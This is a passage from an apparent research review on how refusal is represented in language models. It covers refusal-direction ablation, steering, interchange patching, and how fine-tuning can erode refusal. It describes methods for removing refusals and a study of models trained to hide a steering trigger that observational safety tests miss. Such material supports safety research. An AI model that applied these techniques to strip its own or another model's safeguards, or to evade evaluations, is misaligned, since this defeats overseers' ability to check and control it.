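The same vector can also work on one input and fail on another. Braun found that this happens more often when the examples with and without a behaviour overlap along the steering direction. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a possible explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. A vector for one concept usually contains parts of others, which can help or hinder depending on which concepts are already present in the activation. In their account, one can roughly predict the strength of this effect from the vector and the activation, but not whether it will help.

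### The missing before-and-after comparison

The most direct way to measure the spread would be to run a model on the same text with and without refusal ablation and compare its full activations at every layer. No published study appears to have done this. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction and tracked only the activations' component along another.

The COSMIC study recorded activations during ablation, but it compared those for harmful prompts after ablation with those for ordinary harmless prompts. It also chose the refusal direction that made the two most similar, and looked only at the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts normally differed most. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) found that, as researchers ablated more directions, activations for harmful prompts bunched together and moved closer to those for harmless ones. This suggests that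 ablation removes some of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but it doesn't show how far each activation moves.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) computed the refusal direction at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and of an abliterated version. The average cosine between the two was 0.45, and the lowest was 0.30, at layer 21. The removal alone could produce a change this large, even if the edit did not spread further through later layers. If abliteration removes a direction r, and a layer's refusal direction has cosine c with r, the part that remains after removal has cosine √(1 − c²) with the original. For c = 0.89, that is about 0.46.

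The harmfulness direction, which can still be read after abliteration, changed less. Llorente-Saguer found that it turned by 11 to 42 degrees between chat models and their abliterated versions (cosines of about 0.98 to 0.74). *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts kept the same general arrangement after abliteration in small Qwen models. The rest of the activation could still have changed considerably.

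The closest comparison of complete activations concerns reasoning. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In Qwen3-4B, they compared steered and unsteered activations on the same inputs, one layer after the edit. Steering at low or middle layers left the 20 main directions of variation almost the same and moved the average activation only slightly. Both changed more when they steered near the output, where the vectors were less effective.

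The stability of the main directions is less informative than it seems, because Cai and colleagues subtracted the average activation before calculating them, which also removes any vector that steering adds equally to every token. At the steered layer, the main directions would be identical however strong the vector was. They also found that effective steering directions lie mostly outside the main directions. They measured the spread through only one layer.

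A comparison for refusal would need to use the same text in the steered and unsteered runs, because otherwise it would partly measure the difference between a refusal and an answer. At each layer and token, researchers could calculate the cosine between the two activations and the distance between them as a share of the original activation's length. *GEMS* (2026) reports the cosine from layer 5 to layer 25 for another kind of steering. Even with a cosine of 0.98, two activations of equal length are separated by 20% of that length.

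Researchers could add centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity index, to check whether the prompts keep the same arrangement relative to one another. *Skin-Deep* (2026) used CKA to compare families of models. CKA ignores a shift that is the same for every prompt, so it can't replace the distance measure. Researchers would also need to exclude the refusal component from both activations, since ablation changes it by design.

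The results would need several baselines. Ablating a random direction, scaled to remove an equally large component, would show how much any edit of that size spreads. Rewording the prompt would show how much activations vary when the meaning stays the same. Running the test on harmful and harmless requests would show whether the changes in later layers are specific to requests the model would have refused.

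## 2026: what post-training builds and what refusal depends on

Even comparing all of a model's activations with and without ablation would show only what happens after the edit. How much of the model's knowledge goes into a refusal depends on earlier computation, which is where the hypothetical models A and B differ. In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson studied that computation in OLMo-3, whose developers publish checkpoints from successive stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson tracked moral knowledge and refusal through training, then used interchange patching to test whether refusal draws on the moral knowledge.

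### What changes during OLMo-3's training

Reblitz-Richardson used difference-in-means to find directions for moral content, one from each of three collections of texts. In an illustrative pair of texts, a driver either stops to help a fallen cyclist or slows down behind a cyclist. The study calls the space spanned by the three directions the moral subspace.

This subspace formed early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, its cosine with its fully trained form was already 0.869, and by the end it was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, then turned it by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757. Preference training and reinforcement learning did not turn it further. A new probe trained at each of 25 checkpoints identified moral content without error.

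Refusal developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests in the base model and found that its cosine with the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155. Because 95% of chance values fell below 0.070, the base model seems to have a forerunner of the refusal direction, but a weak one. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noisy estimates don't explain the low cosine. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the forerunner stabilized but came no closer to the chat model's refusal direction.

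Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training reuses the model's moral knowledge but largely builds the refusal direction anew. The study's main comparison, a cosine of 0.999 for the moral subspace against 0.155 for the refusal direction, overstates the difference because the first number covers only pretraining, while the second covers the change from base model to chat model. Over that same change, the moral subspace's cosine was 0.757.

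The two measurements also come from different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the moral directions over the words of a text, but took the refusal direction from a template marker just before the answer. A base model probably does little to prepare a reply at that marker, so many directions there might change a great deal in post-training.

A 40-degree turn does change the moral subspace. Suppose moral content produces a signal of length 10 in the base model. After the turn, a later layer that still responds to the old direction picks up about 7.6 of it, and the end of the vector has moved by about 7. The old and new directions are clearly related, but the turn is much larger than the 17.5 degrees in the earlier example of ablation.

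The turn may still matter little if the model's weights turned to match it. It would help to know how far directions for unrelated concepts, such as gender, turned during the same training. The perfect probe scores aren't enough to tell, because a new probe trained at each checkpoint would find the information wherever it had moved.

Ablating the refusal direction changed the moral directions far less than SFT did, as measured by their cosine with the base model's directions. That cosine was 0.757 before ablation and 0.749 after.

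The low cosine for refusal is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that base models' activations on harmful prompts lined up with the chat models' refusal directions. If harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 along the forerunner, they also differ by 1.55 along a direction whose cosine with it is 0.155.

A low cosine is also weak evidence that post-training has built a new mechanism. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) illustrates this with another behaviour, giving in to a cue in the prompt. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave in 18% of the time. Using prompts without any cue, the researchers subtracted the base model's average activation from that of a fine-tuned version, then added the difference to the base model at one early layer. The rate rose to 87% or 88%, depending on the layer, while a random direction of about the same size had almost no effect. A vector capturing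 the effect of placing eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the prompt raised the rate to between 53% and 62%. The base model therefore seems to have had most of the mechanism already, and adding a constant vector was enough to activate it. The same test for refusal would show whether a base model needs a new mechanism to refuse or only a similar added vector.

### Few effective dimensions at the decision token

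The last template marker before the answer is where Reblitz-Richardson measured the decision to refuse. Activations there vary along surprisingly few dimensions. The study measures this with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activations along their perpendicular main directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If activations vary equally along 15 directions and not at all along others, the ratio is 15. If the variances along three directions are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along the first.

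At the decision token, the ratio was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B. At tokens within the text, it was above 40 in OLMo-3 and above 33 in Qwen and Llama. The ratio is probably lower at the decision token partly because that token is the same marker in every prompt, so its activations differ only in what earlier tokens contribute.

Directions with little variance hardly affect the ratio, so a ratio of 15 doesn't mean that the model can use only 15 directions at this token. The refusal direction is one of these low-variance directions. In OLMo-3, activations varied less along it than along nearly all random directions drawn to match the activations' overall spread. A direction can evidently have a large effect on behaviour while accounting for very little of the variation.

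With so few effective dimensions, unrelated directions overlap a good deal by chance. Reblitz-Richardson checked this by measuring how much of each moral direction lay in the space spanned by the other two. At OLMo-3's decision token, the overlap was 0.40 to 0.47, below the chance threshold of 0.557. Since the moral directions themselves fail this test for moral content, we can't conclude anything from a refusal direction failing it.

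Comparing the refusal direction with a direction for moral judgement at the same token is more informative, but only about the outputs of the two decisions. The judgement direction separates activations that precede approval from those that precede disapproval. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama, all below the thresholds for chance. Llama's results suggest that two decisions can use the same information even when their directions are unrelated.

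### The interchange test

The main test used 42 pairs of matched requests, 23 from the original experiment and 19 from a replication. In an illustrative pair, one request is for help embezzling an employer's funds without getting caught, and the other is for help handling those funds honestly.

The experimenter copies content from one request's run into the other's at the decision token and measures how far the component along the refusal direction moves. The experimenter then repeats the copying, but restricts it to the k leading directions of moral content. The transfer is

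R(k) = change from copying k moral directions / change from copying everything.

A transfer of 1 would mean that the moral directions carry the whole effect, and a transfer of 0 would mean that they carry none of it. The same calculation for the judgement direction shows whether the copied directions contain information that the model uses for moral decisions.

| Moral directions copied | Transfer to judgement | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) |
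|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

As the experimenter copied more directions of moral content, the transfer to judgement kept rising, but the transfer to refusal stopped rising after three directions. Random directions transferred almost nothing to either. Copying only the harm direction gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33, so harm may account for most of the moral content that refusal depends on. Moral content with the harm direction removed still had some effect on refusal, but the effect was too small for the test to measure reliably.

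This is the most direct evidence yet on what a refusal depends on, and it is evidence against the idea that OLMo-3 uses a wide range of its moral knowledge before refusing. Refusal could still depend on a lot of other knowledge. About 76% of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions, and the harm direction alone accounts for only a third of the total. Harm and the remaining moral content together still leave roughly half the effect unexplained. That half could come from technical knowledge, the law, the subject of the request or its wording. Both model A, which uses chemistry and law, and model B, which looks for fifty words, could therefore produce this result.

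Many parts of OLMo-3 appear to contribute to the single refusal direction that ablation removes. The top attention head supplied 11.7% of the heads' specific contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of the whole refusal signal. None of the ten leading heads carried mainly moral content or mainly harm.

One author ran the study, and its main causal result comes from one model. The interval for refusal with 16 directions lies well below the judgement figure of 0.66, but the study gives no interval for the gap between them. For a related difference, measured with the three-direction moral subspace, it reports 0.21 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so that difference could be zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that a clear answer would take about 140 pairs. The original experiment and the replication used the same pairs for judgement, so only the refusal results have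 had a second test.

The transfers measure movement along internal directions, not actual refusals. OLMo-3 also refuses fairly rarely. When requests escalated from planning a budget to laundering money, it refused only about 17% of the most serious ones. On more varied sets of harmful requests, it refused 57.5% or 62%, depending on the set-up.

An ablation experiment also makes it less clear that judgement and refusal are separate. Ablating the judgement direction at one layer raised refusals from 62% to 74%, while ablating random directions changed no refusals. Moral judgement may therefore feed into refusal. But ablating the refusal direction in the same way also raised refusals, to 78%, with 33 requests switching to refusal and 17 to compliance. Only a version of this ablation built into the weights removed refusals. The single-layer edit may just disturb decisions that were already close,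 so the judgement result is hard to interpret.

### Llama draws on broader moral content

The result for Llama-3.1-8B was nearly the opposite. Moral directions had a transfer of 0.85 to refusal and 0.79 to judgement, so refusal depended on moral content at least as broadly as judgement did. Reblitz-Richardson measured transfer at layer 12 because refusal seems to be determined at an earlier layer in Llama than in OLMo-3. Copying harmless content into a harmful request reduced the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16. The table compares the models.

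| Model and layer | Moral directions: transfer to refusal | Harm direction alone: transfer to refusal | Moral directions: transfer to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 0.43 | – | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.38 | About 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

At layer 12, OLMo-3's gap between refusal and judgement shrinks from 0.42 to 0.10, so the claim that its refusal uses much less moral content than its judgement depends a good deal on the layer. The difference between models seems more robust, since moral content at that layer transferred to refusal about twice as strongly in Llama as in OLMo-3. Qwen falls in between. Its refusal used more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether it used as much moral content as its judgement did.

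Llama's broad use of moral content seems to involve more than harm. The harm direction covered only 3.6% of the moral content that drove its refusals. Four harm directions covered about 21%, no more than four directions for positive and negative sentiment did. The reply-inversion result for Llama also didn't replicate, since adding the harm direction flipped no judgements in a rerun with better controls.

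GPT-OSS seems closer to OLMo-3, but the evidence is only correlational because Reblitz-Richardson did not run the interchange test on it. While the model wrote out its reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the remaining moral content.

Ablation results support the difference between Llama and OLMo-3. Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on 48 questions of moral judgement from 0.75 to 0.604 (36 correct answers to 29), while random ablations of the same size left it at about 0.747. Ablating at half strength lowered accuracy by 0.083 while Llama still refused 90% of harmful requests, so the loss wasn't caused by Llama no longer refusing. Accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.79 in OLMo-3 and fell from 0.875 to 0.812 in Qwen, both within the range for random directions.

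Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusal is easy to remove where it depends on little moral content. The edit stopped all refusals in OLMo-3 and Qwen but only lowered Llama's refusal rate from 90% to 47.5%. That edit acted at a single layer, however, and in the July 2026 replication, ablating one direction in every layer stopped Llama-3.1-8B from refusing. So Llama, like model A, can draw on broad moral content to refuse and still stop refusing when one direction is removed. Switching off a behaviour with a small edit therefore doesn't show that the behaviour depends on little of what the model has learned.

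### How the training method shapes refusal

SFT produced the only large turn in OLMo-3's moral directions, and the refusal direction also seems fairly stable after SFT. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (June 2026) tested this in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took a refusal vector from each model after SFT, trained the model further in several ways, and then steered it with the old vector at a range of strengths.

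The old vector usually worked about as well as a new one from the further-trained model. The exception was training in which the researchers steered the preferred answers to amplify refusal. After that, both vectors were less effective at making the model comply. The researchers suggest that the model had an incentive to work around the steering.

The models' behaviour changed more than the vector's effect did. Standard preference training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average safety score from 0.849 to 0.758 and OLMo-3's from 0.874 to 0.830. The team traced this to preference data in which some preferred answers comply with unsafe requests. The training probably changed how readily requests trigger the refusal signal without changing the signal's effect on the output.

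The team then added a term to the training objective that rewarded answers with a larger component along the refusal direction. OLMo-3's safety score rose to 0.947, but the model answered only 80.4% of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% after standard preference training. The direction was useful as a training signal, but training with it still caused excessive refusals, as steering a model along it during use does.

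*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that further training could largely restore a behaviour that steering had changed, while reversing at most 0.79% of the steering edit in the weights.

The refusal direction may depend on how a model first learns to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

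Ordinary SFT, ORPO and reasoning-based SFT each produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other two. In all three models, the ordinary SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the reasoning-based SFT direction. In Gemma, their cosine similarity was still 0.72 to 0.8 in the later layers. This supports Reblitz-Richardson's view that post-training does much to shape the refusal direction.

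The training data may explain some of the differences, because the two kinds of SFT used 20,000 prompts and ORPO used a different set of 11,179. Timing may also matter. When a model reasons before answering, whether it will refuse may not be settled by the end of the prompt. If the refusal direction is extracted at that point, as in the original method, it could differ for this reason rather than because the model refuses in a fundamentally different way.

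On a benchmark of direct harmful requests and jailbreaks, the base version of Llama gave unsafe answers 65.5% of the time. The rate fell to 34.3% after ordinary SFT, 6.7% after reasoning-based SFT and 1.2% after ORPO. But the trained models refused between 34.4% and 59.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 6.0% for the base model.

Nguyen and colleagues then steered the models towards refusal and tested them on 200 knowledge questions. The accuracy of the Llama model trained with ordinary SFT fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a steering strength of 5 and to zero at 10, while Gemma's accuracy barely changed. They interpret this as a sign that safety and general knowledge overlap in Llama but not in Gemma. The result fits with Llama's loss of moral judgement under ablation, but it is much weaker evidence, because activations differ in length between models and the same strength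 can be a far larger change in one than in another. Zero accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also worse than guessing, which suggests that Llama had stopped giving usable answers.

### Safety data in pretraining

If post-training links refusal to knowledge that the model already has, adding safety data earlier in training might strengthen that link. Two studies in 2026 tried this. They show how earlier training affects the model's information about harm and how robust its safeguards are, though neither traced what refusal depends on.

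Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%, and trained a fourth group of models only on safe text. The safety data contained harmful material rewritten with explanations of the danger, along with examples of refusals. In some versions, a special tag also marked harmful text.

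The earlier the safety data began, the better a linear probe could separate safe from harmful text, especially with the tags. In ordinary use before any post-training, however, models that started receiving safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the fewest harmful answers, and those that saw only safe text gave the most. After further training on ordinary maths problems, starting at 20% worked best.

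The earliest start worked best with a search method that generates several possible continuations and drops those the model is likely to tag as harmful. This method directly uses what the model learned from the tags, which had less influence on the answer under ordinary sampling. An early start also meant more safety data in total, so the effects of timing and quantity are partly confounded. But Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer.

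In *Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026), Li, Tang and colleagues went further and trained models to assess text as they produce it. They split pretraining documents into short segments and inserted a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each one. Post-training kept the same format, so the model also labelled the request and its own answer, and learned to stop after an "unsafe" label. The resulting model, also with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted attacks better than one with only standard safety training, though both refused nearly all direct harmful requests.

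The team also built an artificial world of drugs and their effects to test whether removing harmful text is enough. A model could learn that a particular drug causes heart failure, which is a useful warning, but had to refuse when asked to name a drug that would cause it. The researchers removed every text that answered the second kind of question. The model still worked out harmful answers from the warnings, and gave them 30.6% of the time when an attacker supplied the first words of the reply and 43.2% of the time after harmless further training.

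Removing the warnings as well brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. In this world, the researchers could not leave out the harmful ability without also leaving out knowledge the model needed for safe questions. With the warnings kept and safety labels added, the rates were 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%. The labels probably suppressed the ability rather than removing it, since models trained on the same facts without labels could still work out the harmful answers.

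## 2025 and 2026: reasoning, further training and larger models

Most of the evidence about what refusal depends on comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters that answer without reasoning first. Refusal may work differently in larger models, models that write out their reasoning, and models trained further after release.

### Does steering weaken as models grow?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their questions each contained a harmful request and two possible replies, one refusing and one complying. They computed a difference-in-means vector from these two choices at each layer, then added or subtracted it at one layer at a time and measured the change in the probability of choosing the refusal.

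The largest change they could produce was smaller in the larger models. They fitted this curve to the results:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the largest effect. The curve gives 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.091 for the 13-billion one and 0.081 for the 70-billion one. Almost all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter model is nearly as easy to steer as the 13-billion one.

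The curve has three adjustable constants and the study has only three model sizes, so it could fit the data closely even if the true relationship were not exponential. For models with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters, it predicts a change in probability of more than 1, which is impossible. The three models also come from one family released in 2023, so the pattern may not hold for models with other designs or training.

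Arditi and colleagues had already removed most refusals from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model by ablating one direction. Their edit was somewhat less effective in the largest Llama 2 model than in the smallest, but it still made the largest one answer most harmful requests when the default system prompt was absent.

The type of edit may explain much of the contrast. A vector of length 5 is 10% of an activation of length 50 but only 5% of one of length 100, so adding a vector of fixed length can have less effect when activations are longer. Ablation removes the activation's entire component along the direction, whatever its size. Llama-3 70B fits this explanation, because adding its refusal direction made refusal only slightly more likely than not, while ablating the direction removed most refusals.

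In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how much the choice of strength matters. They steered 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris rather than refusal. In the Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the length of an unscaled vector varied from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. With unscaled vectors and a fixed layer, larger models seemed easier to steer, the opposite of what Ali and colleagues found.

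Wu and colleagues then scaled every vector to the activations and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. The effect still rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, but the 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.73, so there may be no trend or a moderate one. Steering had a clear effect in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

Other comparisons of model sizes also conflict. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that steering worked significantly better in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model than in a 32-billion-parameter one in 8 of 16 settings, and worse in 2. Its measure combined steering success with the coherence and diversity of the text, so the larger model may have scored lower because its text was worse, rather than because the vector had less effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of steerable concepts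 rose from 5 of 23 in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found that refusal was not always harder to remove from the newer model.

No published study appears to have compared refusal steering across the sizes of a recent model family while matching steering strengths as Wu and colleagues propose. Outside researchers can't edit the activations of closed models, so none of these results cover the most capable systems.

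### Models that notice or recover from steering

A capable model might correct for steering while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for this by amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the question while five Llama and Gemma models answered 38 requests for explanations. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability and steered with a feature for body positions, it began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

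When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of its answers. 3.8% of all its answers improved after a restart, compared with fewer than 1% in the four smaller models. None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the topic raised the share of answers that improved after a restart to 14.8%. The study included only one model of this size, so it can't show whether size, design or training made the difference.

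The model may mostly react to its own off-topic text rather than to the edit to its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. However, after correcting itself, the steered model stayed on topic better than it did after an ordinary on-topic opening of the same length, and the text accounted for only about half of that improvement.

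These experiments didn't involve refusal. Recovery may be less likely when a model has lost its refusal direction, because its answer still fits the question, unlike the obviously off-topic answers that steering towards body positions produces.

Training can make models much better at reporting that they are being steered. *Steering Awareness* describes seven models trained to do this, the best of which detected 95.5% of injected vectors with no false alarms. But the trained models were easier to steer than before on both factual and safety tests, so detecting a vector evidently doesn't enable a model to resist it.

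Researchers also dispute what the reports mean. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asked models whether someone had altered the text, altered their activations, or changed nothing. The models could not reliably distinguish altered text from altered activations, which suggests that they are sensitive to irregularities in general. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to features that respond to many different injected vectors and suppress a default answer of "no". Base models lack this circuit. The two findings are compatible, since features that respond to so many different vectors could also respond to odd text.

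### Refusal in models that reason in writing

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and each word it writes becomes input for the next. If an edit weakens the refusal signal in the activations, the written reasoning could restore it.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested how much reasoning affects refusal in four open models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, the researchers had a model write five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers from different chains, so the end of the prompt doesn't fully determine whether these models refuse.

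For requests where the reasoning made the most difference, its first sentence often decided whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. For such requests in GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning determined the outcome more gradually.

Ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, where Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removed refusal cleanly. But it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

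In *Beyond a Single Direction* (May 2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues separated the effect of the activations from that of the written reasoning. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

| Reasoning before the answer | Steered during the answer? | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% or 43%, depending on the vector |
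| None | Yes | 70% |
| Written anew under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written earlier under steering | No | 48% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the reasoning text itself partly determines whether the model complies. The model wrote these answers with unedited activations, yet it complied with about half of the requests because of the reasoning it had been given. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because the study has no matching run that omits both reasoning and steering. Some of the increase from 39% could come from removing the reasoning rather than from steering.

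Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust to edits of their activations, but this holds only while the original reasoning stays in place. When steering applied from the start, including while the model wrote its reasoning, the model answered 94% of the requests, about as many as steered chat models do. A single direction can therefore still control refusal in this model, partly by changing what the model writes before it answers.

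The result comes from one model, which learned to reason by imitating a larger one and has no documented safety training of its own. GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason explicitly about safety rules, so its written reasoning may matter in a different way.

### How harmless training can weaken refusal

Developers often train a chat model further on harmless material to improve it at some task, but the model may then start to answer harmful requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues proposed an explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026). After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instructions, its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

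According to an earlier explanation, a few unusual examples damage safety by pushing the weights against it. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the examples that conflicted least with safety. This reduced the damage in most comparisons, but the rate of harmful answers still exceeded 52% every time. Conflict between the examples and safety therefore worsens the damage but isn't necessary for it.

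In their own account, the model still represents the request as harmful, but the training disrupts the last steps that turn this representation into a refusal. To locate those steps, they measured how sensitive refusals are to each block of weights. For each example, let g be the list of rates at which the log-probability of a target answer changes with each weight. They averaged over examples to get the matrix

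F = average of ggᵀ.

The largest eigenvalue of F is the average squared rate of change along the most sensitive direction. The target answers were refusals of harmful requests and, for comparison, correct answers to science questions. In the original model, the leading direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. After the harmless training, the largest eigenvalue in the last layer's MLP rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only about 1.2-fold for science answers.

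This increase could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause, because log-probabilities become more sensitive as an answer becomes less likely. For a single token with probability p, the log-probability changes with the token's own score at a rate of 1 − p. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the squared rate rises from 0.01 to 0.81. A model that has stopped refusing for any reason should therefore show greater sensitivity somewhere. This doesn't explain why the increase was confined to the last few layers.

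The team also copied activations from the safe model into the further-trained one at the first token of the answer. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But a model computes its next-word probabilities directly from that activation, so copying it would transfer almost any behaviour. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative. When the researchers converted each layer's activations into word predictions, refusal words still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but compliant words overtook them.

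Refusal also came back quickly. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This is good evidence that much of the mechanism had survived, and Huang, Chen and Dong also found rapid relearning. Guo and colleagues also point out that starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut one model's harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. That is weaker evidence, because Qi and colleagues saw a similar drop in base models with no safety training.

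The damage extended beyond safety. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, losing almost a third of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen's score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so Qwen is the better example of refusal failing while knowledge stays mostly intact.

The rate of harmful answers depends a good deal on how much the training can change the model. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After LoRA training on 100 harmless examples, Llama gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time and Qwen 4.5%, both below their starting rates. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 44.8% and 9.1%.

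### Tests that observe and tests that intervene

A model could also keep refusing even though its internal state has moved much closer to compliance. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (June 2026), Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues built such models to find out which safety tests would detect them. They trained copies of three small chat models to refuse as usual, but to comply when a specific vector, 6% as long as the average activation, was present at one middle layer.

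The table compares each original model with its altered copy. The probe score is the gap between a probe's average ratings of unsafe and safe answers, where 1 means complete separation.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B: original → altered | Llama 3.2 3B: original → altered | Qwen 2.5 3B: original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: direct harmful requests answered | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Observe: probe score | 0.995 → 0.994 | 0.997 → 0.995 | 0.989 → 0.988 |
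| Intervene: harmful answers after an optimised push | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Intervene: harmful answers after steering | 0% → 96% | 8% → 83% | 17% → 88% |
| Intervene: steps of harmful training until 80% of answers are harmful | 10 → 5 | 16.7 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

The altered models scored as safe as the originals or slightly safer on the observing tests, but every intervening test distinguished them from the originals. The steering result mainly confirms that the construction worked, because the researchers steered with the kind of direction they had trained the copies to respond to. The optimised push is better evidence, since the search for it didn't use that direction. Random pushes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time.

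The altered models also broke down faster when trained on harmful data unrelated to how they were built. The researchers first checked after five training steps, so the real difference may be larger than the table shows.

The probe may have failed because it was trained to distinguish refusals from compliant answers using activations during the answer, and the altered models did write refusals. At the last token of the prompt, their activations were close to those of an openly harmful model through the middle layers. An observing test at that token might have caught them, but it would have needed the harmful model for comparison. The study therefore shows that the observing tests it used can fail, but other such tests might still work.

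Tests that intervene on a model need a baseline, because optimised steering made even the original Qwen model give harmful answers 48% of the time. A high rate on its own therefore isn't evidence of a hidden change.

Jiang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces models like these. They ran the same tests on four released chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no large effect. The clearest sign of weakness was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a push along the harmful direction and 8 of 60 after a push along a random direction.

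### Training harmfulness and refusal together

*HARC* (July 2026), short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, describes a method for training a model so that its harm and refusal signals appear together, to address cases where it recognises harm but doesn't refuse. Before training, some jailbreaks suppressed only the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, others suppressed only the harm signal, and one kind suppressed both. With the first two kinds, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing the harmful answer, but too late to stop it.

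HARC therefore trains the model both at the end of the prompt and during the answer. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine for the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

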